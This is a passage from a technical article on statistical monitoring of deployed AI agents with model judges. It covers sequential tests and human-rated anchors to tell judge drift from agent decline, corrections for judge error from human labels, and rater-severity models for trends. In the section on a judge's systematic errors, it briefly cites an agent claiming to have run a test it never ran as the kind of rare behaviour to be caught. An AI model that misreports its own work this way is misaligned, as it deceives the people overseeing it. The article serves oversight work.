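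The alarm threshold follows from Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with one unit, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100, because a larger chance would make the average winnings exceed the original stake. The test runs ten bets at once, one for each direction (stricter or more lenient) on each of five qualities. A threshold of 100 gives each bet a false-alarm risk of at most 1%, so the total risk is at most 10%. This limit holds however long the test runs and however often someone checks it.

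The human ratings do not affect the size of the expected shift, because each anchor's rating stays the same when the judge changes. A company without human ratings could use the original judge's stored scores instead. This would probably detect a change sooner, because each anchor would be compared with itself. Human ratings can also show whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

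### Deciding between the judge and the agent

If the strong judge becomes stricter, both tests may raise an alarm, because both use it. The main test may raise its alarm first, before the judge has scored enough anchors. Li therefore adds a guard window of *W* outputs after a main alarm, during which the company waits to see whether the anchor test raises one too.

| Main test | Anchor test | Verdict |
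|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change detected |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or at most *W* outputs later | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm, or alarm more than *W* outputs later | Agent |

Only a change in the judge can cause a true anchor alarm, so if only the agent has changed, the risk of a "judge" verdict is at most 10% for any *W*. But with a wider window, the company must wait longer before it can attribute a decline to the agent.

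The anchor test has to gather evidence at least about as fast as the main test. When Li used 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 outputs, an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores led to the wrong verdict, "agent", in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one scored after every five outputs, this never happened on the same data. A company that uses sparse anchors may therefore be unjustifiably confident that its agent has changed.

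### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A simpler approach is to compare recent anchor scores with the baseline using an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives, but repeating the test raises the risk of a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, a single test on an unchanged judge has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Tests on overlapping sets of recent scores are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but a false alarm is still almost certain if the testing continues indefinitely.

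The same applies to NAEP's limit of ±1.5. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, five independent checks of a question would have a more than 50% chance of wrongly stopping the raters at least once.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, which included 240 anchor scores. A *z*-test on a rolling window of recent scores raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. In 16 of the 60 streams where the judge changed after output 300, the test raised its alarm before the change. Li calls this test the industry default but gives no evidence of how many companies use it.

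The betting test raised a false alarm in two of 60 unchanged streams (3%), but it was slower than the rolling test. After a switch to a slightly more lenient judge, it needed a median of 498 outputs to raise an alarm, compared with 130. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method that adds up departures from the baseline until the total crosses a threshold. With a threshold set on separate unchanged streams, it had a false-alarm rate of 8% but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

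### Results for two real judge changes

Li first used 1,498 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on five qualities, and then repeated the experiments with the same settings on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper presents this as a silent version update, although its appendix describes the replacement as a smaller model. Flash scored most qualities slightly higher, by at most 0.072. The other change kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but made its prompt stricter, with an instruction to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on the chatbot answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries.

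| Experiment | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient judge: change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", *W* = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", *W* = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Decline in the agent only: verdict "agent" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change: false alarm from the betting test | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
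| No change: false alarm from the rolling *z*-test | 75% | 67% |

The detection rate in the first row differs from the 97% that another table in the paper gives for chatbot answers, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the judge changed. No run attributed the lenient change to the agent, but this is weak evidence for the method, because the main test looks only for falls in scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Detection also depended heavily on the number of anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 outputs, the anchor test found the lenient change in 7% of runs.

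The strict prompt is a harder test because it could trigger the main alarm. The wider guard window corrected most of the wrong verdicts on the chatbot answers. Results were better for the summaries because the strict prompt lowered their scores further. As Li's theory predicts, the anchor test therefore found the change sooner, after a median of 205 outputs compared with 370 for the chatbot answers. The abstract reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for the summaries, but the detailed results contain only 120 runs.

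These runs are not fully independent, because each one replays stored scores for the same set of answers in a different random order. The experiments therefore cover only two judge changes and two kinds of text. Li also simulated the agent's decline by replacing the outputs on one topic with poor ones that the cheap judge overrated. The main test missed this decline in 17 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that a company's agent is stable.

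Replaying stored scores also makes the baseline unrealistically exact. In practice, a judge's repeated scores vary, so a baseline from one pass will be slightly off. A test designed to run indefinitely would eventually detect that error and wrongly report that the judge had changed. Averaging several passes over the anchors before monitoring starts would make this false alarm less likely.

### When the agent and the judge change together

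In half of the strict-prompt runs, the agent got worse at the same time as the judge became stricter. Li's rule is designed to return "judge" in this case, because the judge change makes the main alarm unreliable. On the chatbot answers with the wider window, 53 of the 110 verdicts counted as correct came from these runs. Each was right about the judge but did not show that the agent had also got worse. The other seven runs with both changes returned "agent", which was also half right, but Li counts them as errors.

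A "judge" verdict therefore means that the company should stop relying on the main test until it has a new baseline. The agent may have changed too. To check, the company can subtract the anchor shift from the change in the agent's scores, if the shift appears uniform, or have the new judge score random outputs from before and after the alarm. Re-scoring is better because it doesn't assume that the judge changed equally on all outputs.

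The anchor test compares only average scores, so it can also miss a judge change that raises some outputs' scores and lowers others by the same amount. The two real changes both reordered the outputs considerably. Under the strict prompt, only 26% of summaries kept the same overall score, and the lenient judge's verbosity scores for the chatbot answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with the original judge's. Zhang and Yang's 200-call audit is a useful addition because it checks for changes in ranking.

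A change confined to one topic is also hard to detect, because Li pools the anchors across topics. If a new judge is stricter only about code and a tenth of the anchors contain code, a shift of 0.3 on those anchors moves the overall average by 0.03. Separate tests for each topic would detect such a change more easily but would need more anchors.

Human ratings can also become outdated. If a company changes its refund policy, answers that people once rated as correct may now be wrong. A judge that uses the new policy will score those answers differently from the old ratings, and the test will show a change in the judge. Li recommends having people rate the anchors again periodically. The baseline must be recalculated each time.

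### What anchors cost compared with re-scoring

The main advantage of anchors over re-scoring is that they can reveal a judge change while it is happening. For short outputs, the cost of calling the judge is rarely a reason to choose them. At Li's price per call, one pass over 200 anchors costs 31 cents, while re-scoring 100,000 outputs costs $156. The full monitor costs about $100 for 100,000 outputs, roughly $31 for the anchors and the rest for the main test. That is about 64% of the cost of having the strong judge score every output.

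Scoring one anchor for every five outputs is too slow for an agent with little traffic. The betting test needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the lenient judge, which would take five weeks at 100 outputs a week. The company could instead score all 200 anchors every week for 31 cents, as long as it used a test that allows for repeated checks.

Long transcripts change the comparison because vendors charge for each token a judge reads and writes. Li's price is for about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. A transcript can be far longer, since a tool may return the full text of a web page or code file. With 60,000 tokens of input, each call would cost nearly 100 times as much, or up to about $0.16 at the same rates.

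| Task | Outputs of about 600 tokens | Transcripts of about 60,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score 200 anchors once | $0.31 | up to $31 |
| Re-score 500 random outputs from each of two periods | $1.56 | up to $156 |
| Score an anchor after every fifth of 100,000 outputs | $31 | up to $3,120 |
| Re-score an archive of 100,000 outputs | $156 | up to $15,600 |

When transcripts are long, regularly re-scoring a small anchor set is much cheaper than re-scoring the whole archive after every suspected change. If the anchor scores shift, the company can re-score a random sample from each period to measure the change in the agent. Human ratings may cost more than either, since someone has to read 200 long transcripts. A company that can't afford human ratings can still detect a judge change from the original judge's scores, but it won't know which judge is more accurate.

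## Correcting a judge's systematic errors with human labels

Anchors can show that a judge hasn't changed, but it may still make the same mistakes every month. Scoring more outputs averages out random noise but does not remove these mistakes. They matter most in yes-or-no judgements of rare behaviour, such as whether an agent claimed to have run a test that it never ran. Because most outputs are good, a judge that wrongly flags only a few per cent of them can raise more false alarms than true ones.

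### How a judge distorts a rare rate

Sensitivity and specificity measure the errors of a judge that flags bad outputs, if human verdicts count as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 4% of an agent's outputs are bad. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 320 of the 400 bad ones. It also flags 5% of the 9,600 good ones, which adds 480 false alarms. The observed rate is therefore 8.0%, twice the true rate. In general,

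observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the agent improves and the true rate of misbehaviour halves to 2%, the observed rate falls by less than a fifth, to 6.5%.

Now suppose the agent's true misbehaviour rate stays at 4% and the judge's specificity rises to 0.97, perhaps because customers start asking simpler questions that confuse the judge less often. The observed rate falls from 8.0% to 6.1%. On a chart of raw flags, this unchanged agent would seem to have improved more than one that had halved its misbehaviour.

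### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the original error rates, an observed rate of 8.0% becomes 0.03/0.75, or 4%, and an observed rate of 6.5% becomes 2%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction works badly with a weak judge.

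A company has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this set. They simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

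Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested, but the average intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

A company that pays for human labels could also ignore the judge and use the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than using only the labels, assuming an unlimited supply of judged outputs. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and, by the same formula, above about 96.5% when the true rate is 4%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

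### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every output, people label a random subset, and the analyst corrects the judge's mean by the average gap in that subset:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled outputs

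Suppose an agent produces 20,000 outputs in a month and people label 1,000 of them, using 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. They find 40 bad outputs, while the judge flags 80 of the same 1,000, so the average gap (human label minus judge label) is −4.0 percentage points. If the judge flags 8.6% of the other 19,000, the corrected rate is 8.6 − 4.0 = 4.6%. The same formula works for scores on a scale.

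The subset is random, so the judge's mistakes are about as common in it as in the rest of the month's outputs. This makes the corrected estimate unbiased, whatever causes the mistakes. It can still be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example, the judge and the people would disagree on about 56 of the 1,000 outputs, and a correction based on 56 disagreements is noisier than a count of 40 bad outputs.

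A refined version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected rate and the human-only rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight that minimises the variance. In the example, the corrected rate gets a weight of 0.37, and the combined estimate is 4.2%. With the ideal weight, adding the judge cannot make the estimate less precise, but in practice the analyst has to estimate that weight.

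The following table compares the methods for the judge in the example, with a true rate of 4%, 1,000 human labels and 19,000 other judged outputs.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Human-only labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.62 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.00 | about 390 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 0.76 | about 660 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.53 | about 1,400 |
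| People label 300 flagged and 700 unflagged outputs | 0.40 | about 2,400 |

The last row uses the stratified sampling that Williams and colleagues suggest for rare behaviours, with the judge as the filter. About 40% of flagged outputs are bad, compared with fewer than 1% of unflagged ones, so people learn more from each label if they read a larger share of the flagged outputs. They still need to read hundreds of unflagged outputs, because only those can reveal what the judge misses.

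### How many labels a judge can save

For yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted version if people label outputs chosen uniformly at random. However many outputs the judge scores, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.29, so the limit is about 1.4.

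Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds at its task. This condition is easy to meet when the task is to avoid misbehaviour. An agent that behaves well in 96% of cases has a 96% success rate, so the factor can exceed two only if the judge is wrong about fewer than 4% of outputs. The judge in the example is wrong about 5.6%. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand outputs, the judge would have to be wrong less than once in a thousand.

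High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would agree with people on 96% of the outputs, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues estimated the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor somewhat.

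The limit is looser if judging is much easier than doing the task, as may be true when the judge checks a transcript for a test the agent claimed to have run. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. The proof also assumes uniform sampling, which is why the saving from labelling extra flagged outputs can exceed a factor of two in the table.

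### Why one calibration is not enough for a trend

A company might label outputs once, in March, and apply the same correction every month. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. An old prediction-powered gap becomes invalid when the true rate changes, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the true rate in the first example falls to 2%, the observed rate is 6.5%, and applying the old gap of −4.0 points gives an estimate of 2.5% instead of 2%.

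Both corrections fail if the judge's specificity changes. Suppose again that the true rate stays at 4%, but specificity rises to 0.97. Rogan–Gladen with the March error rates corrects the observed 6.1% to 1.4%, and subtracting the March gap gives 2.1%. Although the agent had not changed, the raw rate fell by about a quarter and the Rogan–Gladen estimate fell by almost two thirds.

The same judge can have very different error rates on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark biology answers from two small models. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one calibration for both models put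 it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. A new release of an agent could cause the same problem if it makes different mistakes or words them more convincingly.

The cases can also change while the agent stays the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge's resulting loss of agreement with people "judge drift", even though the judge itself is fixed. The researchers used 600 German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. From these they built streams of 500 turns in which the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. They measured the average gap between the judge's score and the mean of three human ratings.

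Their figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-5.4-nano's error with its original prompt. The error fell from about 0.83 points just before the change to about 0.62 just after on one type of stream, and rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75 on another. The judge was the same throughout, but its error changed, so a correction estimated on the first part of either stream could have been wrong for the second.

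The experiment mainly tested whether rewriting the judge's prompt from time to time could restore agreement. Some of the rewritten prompts fit the earlier cases too closely. In one set of streams, a method that rewrites only the rubric reduced the error to 0.36 before the change, but just after the change the error was 1.10, considerably worse than with the original prompt. The error rose to 1.33 after the next rewrite, which followed turn 265. This may be because half of the ratings used for that rewrite, and all of the ratings used to choose among the candidate rubrics, came from before the change. After the final rewrite at turn 417, the error fell to 0.44.

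By the end of the streams, all 12 combinations of judge and rewriting method beat the original prompt again, but most did not regain their full earlier advantage. Kleinkop and colleagues supplied human ratings immediately and for every turn, so a real company with fewer and later ratings would probably recover more slowly. Each rewrite also creates a new judge version, whereas using the labels to correct the rate does not change the judge.

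A judge's error rates do not always change much. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports on a judge that screened short texts explaining why a service recommended a title. People labelled about 300 of these texts each week during a large trial. The team needed these continuing labels to know that the judge stayed within the range of human agreement on every measure, even for newly added titles.

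### Spreading the labels over time

The safest plan is to label a new random sample from every period and calculate each period's correction from its own labels. This takes more labelling than a single calibration. With 1,000 labels in each of two months and the best-weighted method, a fall from 4% to 2% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the company could be fairly sure the fall was real. With 200 labels a month, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the same fall could be due to chance.

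Pooling labels across months to save money is risky, even when a test finds no difference in the judge's errors between those months. A random sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 bad outputs, which gives sensitivity a standard error of about six points, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 could easily go unnoticed. In a second subject, mathematics, Fiedler found that Mistral Large's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but a shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically level.

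If the judge's errors vary by type of output, the company can correct each type separately, as with anchors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly allows for judges with uneven error rates.

Another option is to label more when something seems wrong. Li tested this with a strong judge instead of human labellers, raising the sampling rate on a topic as evidence of a decline built up. The system found declines at 21% to 28% of the cost of having the strong judge score everything, but more slowly. On the faintest declines it was no better than a fixed rate with the same budget. For a published trend, it seems better to label a fixed minimum of outputs in every period and weight any extra labels as in a stratified sample.

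A company that publishes corrected rates should also publish the raw rates, the number of human labels behind each correction, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each period with confidence intervals. Fiedler recommends most of this when comparing models, and advises weaker claims when J is low or differs between the models.

### When labellers disagree or change their standards

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. But people make mistakes too, and for rare behaviour their false alarms matter as much as the judge's. Suppose labellers catch 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If the true rate is 4%, they will report 4.6%. If they become stricter and wrongly flag 2%, they will report 5.5%. The corrected rate will rise by the same amount, because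 the correction ties the judge's average to the human labels.

How disagreements are settled can change the reported rate just as much. If the company replaced these stricter labellers' single verdicts with the majority verdict of three people, and their mistakes were independent, the reported rate would fall from 5.5% to 4.0%. The number of labellers per output and the rule for settling ties should therefore be the same in every period.

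Disagreement between human labellers also makes it harder to check the judge. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, the range of acceptable performance widens when people disagree more, so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. This is reasonable, but a real decline in the judge's performance could go unnoticed in a week with many hard cases.

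A company can detect a change in human standards with trend scoring, a method used in school assessments. The current labellers relabel a random sample of March's outputs, blind and mixed with June's. If they label 5.5% of the March sample bad and the earlier labellers labelled 4.6% of it bad, the standard has probably become stricter. The company can then compare March and June using only the new labels.

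Some disagreements between labellers are about what counts as bad, and more checking won't settle them. In these cases, the company can calculate the trend twice, first counting an output as bad if any labeller flagged it, then only if all of them did. If the rate of bad outputs decreases under both rules, the conclusion doesn't depend on how strict the definition is. If it decreases under only one, the result depends on the disputed outputs, and the company should describe them alongside the figure.

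## Estimating a trend from noisy batches

After scoring and correcting its batches, a company has a short series of averages, perhaps one a month, and wants to know whether the agent is improving and how fast. It can fit a straight line to the averages to estimate the trend, but the estimate can look far more precise than it is, because the raters may have changed and all the outputs from one fortnight share whatever was unusual about that fortnight.

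### Separating the agent from its raters

The basic model treats a score as a sum:

score = state of the agent in that period + severity of the rater + noise

The score that rater *r* gives an output from period *t* is *y* = θₜ + γᵣ + ε. A rater can be a person or a version of the judge. The state θₜ is the average score that a reference rater would give the agent's outputs from period *t*. The severity γᵣ is how far rater *r* scores above or below the reference rater on the same outputs, so it is negative for a strict rater. The noise ε covers the difficulty of the case and the variation between repeated scores of one output.

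If each rater scores a different period, we can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from the agent and how much from differences in the raters' strictness. Suppose judge version A gives March's outputs an average of 7.0 and version B gives April's 6.5. The agent may have got half a point worse, if both versions are equally strict, or half a point better, if B is a full point stricter than A. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and scoring another 10,000 outputs in the same way wouldn't show which is right.

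The company can compare two raters if both score some of the same outputs. Suppose rater A gives March's outputs an average of 7.0, and rater B gives April's an average of 6.5. If B also scores a random sample of March's outputs and gives them an average of 6.0, then B is about one point stricter than A. A would have given April's outputs about 7.5, so the agent has improved by about half a point. Not every pair of raters needs to share a batch. If A and B overlap in March, and B and C in June, the company can compare A with C through B. Each link adds error, though, and four independent links with a standard error of 0.05 each have a combined standard error of 0.10.

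The comparison within a batch is fair only if the raters receive similar outputs. A reviewer who always gets the hardest cases will look strict. Having two judge versions score the same outputs avoids this problem, but human reviewers seldom have time to do this. The trend estimate also depends on each rater's severity staying constant. If all the raters become more lenient together, the agent will seem to improve.

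When one judge version re-scores every batch, γ cancels out. A company that has only live scores from several judge versions can create the missing overlap afterwards by using a version that still runs to score outputs from the other periods.

### Letting the agent's state move

The model so far estimates each batch separately and ignores its neighbours. But an agent's state in mid-June is probably close to its state in early June, so each batch carries some information about the next. A local-level model expresses this by adding a second equation:

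state at the next batch = state at this batch + random movement

The change in the state from one batch to the next has an average of zero and a variance of *q* for each week between them. If *q* is zero, the state never changes and the best estimate is one average over all the batches. If *q* is very large, neighbouring batches don't help to estimate the state, so each estimate has to come from its own batch alone.

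Smoothing finds the compromise. Say the current estimate of the state is 0.20, with a variance of 0.002, and *q* is 0.004. After two weeks without new evidence the variance has grown to 0.002 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.010. A new batch then gives 0.40, with a sampling variance of 0.010. The weight on the new batch is

variance before the batch / (variance before the batch + sampling variance) = 0.010/0.020 = 0.5

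and the estimate moves halfway, to 0.30. With a *q* of only 0.0005, the weight would be 0.23 and the estimate would move to 0.25. After working forwards through the batches, the method works backwards, so that later batches also improve the earlier estimates. The latest point on a smoothed chart has no later batches to support it, and it may move when the next one arrives.

The analyst estimates *q* by comparing the differences between neighbouring batches with what sampling error alone would produce. If batches are two weeks apart and each has a standard error of 0.05, sampling error gives the difference between neighbours a variance of 0.005. If the average squared difference were 0.015, the remaining 0.010 would be attributed to two weeks of movement, so the estimate of *q* would be 0.005 a week.

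### An interviewing agent from March to August 2026

Zhang and Esposito applied both equations to micro1's agent for interviewing job candidates. The results are preliminary. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Professor Mark Esposito*, and he gives a testimonial on micro1's product page for the agent.

Three people scored the 2,611 recordings. Reviewer A worked on all 14 batches, reviewer B joined in May, and reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Their rubric had nine families of items, including conversation structure, latency (how long the agent takes to respond) and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. The researchers averaged the nine family scores into an index, expressed in standard deviations.

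A recording's reviewer predicted its score much better than its date did. Batch dates explained 1.4% of the variance in the index, and adding the reviewers raised this to 16.2%. Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's on the same batches, but the difference depended on what they were scoring. He was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on latency, where a reviewer must decide how long a pause is too long, and only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. He flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session, 2.2 percentage points less often than she did. A single correction for strictness would therefore leave errors in the scores for individual families.

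The reviewer terms make a large difference to the trend:

| Analysis of the index | Change per month (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Adjusted for reviewers | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| Reviewer A's scores alone | 0.124 | 0.023 |
| Adjusted, using only changes between releases | 0.125 | 0.032 |

The smoothed index rose by 0.53 between 29 March and 10 August, with a standard error of 0.07. The result for reviewer A alone is the most persuasive because it doesn't require an estimate of the gap between reviewers. That gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine shared batches, more than sampling error would explain. In the batch of 1 June, where the gap was smallest, the adjusted estimate is about 0.13 higher than the estimate from reviewer A's scores alone. Errors of this size have little effect on a five-month trend but could mislead anyone studying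 a single batch.

We can't tell from Reviewer A's scores whether she became more lenient. Because the rubric did not change, Zhang and Esposito assume that her standards held steady. Trend scoring would test that assumption directly. She would score some of the March recordings again, mixed in with August's, without knowing which month each came from.

The changing mix of applicants is a more serious problem. The growth in software roles overlapped with a rise in critical failures in spring, and the shift away from referrals overlapped with the summer's improvement. Standardising the mix would require each applicant's role and source, which the scored recordings don't include. The archive may also have caused some of the apparent failures. Engineers noted in August that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording started and overwrote the first. A reviewer could mistake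 the damaged recording for a fault in the agent, and problems with sound and picture made up 73% of critical failures.

Support tickets provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Between 5 May and 17 September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical-issue tickets, which the same users file through the same system. The number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but interviews roughly doubled, so tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. This figure depends on the dates used. If the series stops on 31 August, the decline is 3.8% a month and no longer distinguishable from zero, though for June to August alone it is 14%. Users may also have become less inclined to complain. Zhang and Esposito reasonably treat the tickets as support for the direction of the trend but not its size. They don't claim that evaluating the agent caused it to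 improve, because the firm evaluated it throughout and so there is no basis for comparison.

### Applying the model to judge versions

The study had no model judges. Zhang and Esposito argue that a new judge version behaves like a new reviewer, but the evidence for this comes from elsewhere. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a company that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

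Sunkavalli's preregistered study, published as a preprint, also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. A company that switched between them without overlap would have recorded a decline larger than the interviewing agent's five-month improvement. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, though a single calibration was typically off by about seven points.

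Judges differ by more than a constant offset. In Sunkavalli's data, differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for another 14.3%. Those disagreements largely average out over a big batch, unless they concern something that has changed in the agent. The judges also tended to compress the scale on two of four sets of English essays, marking weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. They showed no such pattern on the third set and did the reverse on the fourth.

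The additive model has a further weakness with pass rates and short scales, because scores cannot rise past the top. Educational testers often use a many-facet Rasch model instead:

log [P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the rubric item, α is the severity of the rater (now positive for a strict one) and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. The steps can differ in difficulty, so moving from 4 to 5 can require a bigger improvement than moving from 2 to 3.

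A pass-or-fail item has only one step, which δ can absorb. If θ − δ rises from 0 to 1, the pass rate rises by 15 points with a lenient judge (α = −1), from 73% to 88%, and by 23 points with a strict judge (α = 1), from 27% to 50%. Adding a fixed number of points to the pass rate would not remove this difference, but on the log-odds scale the improvement is 1 for both judges.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted this model to nine language models that had rated the hatefulness of social media comments on ten items. The language models and people ranked the comments in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. But the language models needed much stronger evidence to rate a comment as dehumanising or calling for violence, so their severity varied by item, as reviewer B's did. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to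 human and language-model raters separately, so it doesn't assume that the two groups use the same scale.

Even a Rasch model assumes that all raters distinguish good outputs from bad ones equally sharply. The new version of Mistral, which gave 93% of proposals the same score, would break that assumption. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits seven judges with a model that has an extra parameter for this sharpness, and the parameter can differ between wordings of the judge's prompt. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead drops the assumption that a rater's earlier scores do not affect later ones. A judge that scores every output in a fresh conversation should not need that extension.

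For a long series with stable judges and scores well below the ceiling, the additive model is probably adequate, and it is much easier to explain than the Rasch model. If scores are close to the ceiling or the judges differ greatly in severity, it is worth fitting both models and checking that they show a trend in the same direction.

### Why larger batches stop helping

Once the raters are comparable, the precision of a straight-line trend depends on the error in each batch and on how the batches are spread over time:

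standard error of the slope = error of one batch / √(sum of squared distances from the middle date)

Six monthly batches lie 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 months on either side of their midpoint. The squares of these six distances add up to 17.5, and the square root of that sum is 4.18. If each batch has a standard error of 0.05, the slope has a standard error of 0.05/4.18, or 0.012 per month.

This calculation assumes that only sampling error moves a batch away from the line. But a whole batch may also shift because a search tool fails for a week, a marketing campaign brings in inexperienced users, or an engineer changes a setting without recording it. If such shocks are independent between batches and have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of one batch is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.112, and the standard error of the slope more than doubles, to 0.027.

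| Plan | Slope error without shocks | Slope error with shocks of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six monthly batches | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| The same, with four times as many outputs in each | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| The same, with unlimited outputs | 0 | 0.024 |
| Twelve half-monthly batches, each half the size | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Twelve monthly batches | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Quadrupling the outputs in each batch barely improves the estimate, because they all share the same shock. With the spread of 0.89 that Zhang and Esposito found between interviews, a batch of 300 would carry about as much information as 63 independent interviews, and an unlimited batch about as much as 80. Splitting the same number of outputs into more batches helps more if the shocks don't last from one batch to the next, but measuring for twice as long helps most.

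Rater bias also limits how accurate an estimate can be. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) simulated leaderboards of 30 models. When some models faced certain judges or opponents more often than other models did, rankings based on simple averages stopped improving well short of the true ranking, even with the largest samples. Their method, which estimates the biases, came closer, but the simulation favoured it by including the same kinds of bias that it estimates.

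### Few batches and shared errors

Ordinary regression software treats each output as independent evidence, so it counts 300 outputs in each of six batches as 1,800 independent observations. Clustered standard errors correct this by allowing errors within a batch to be correlated.

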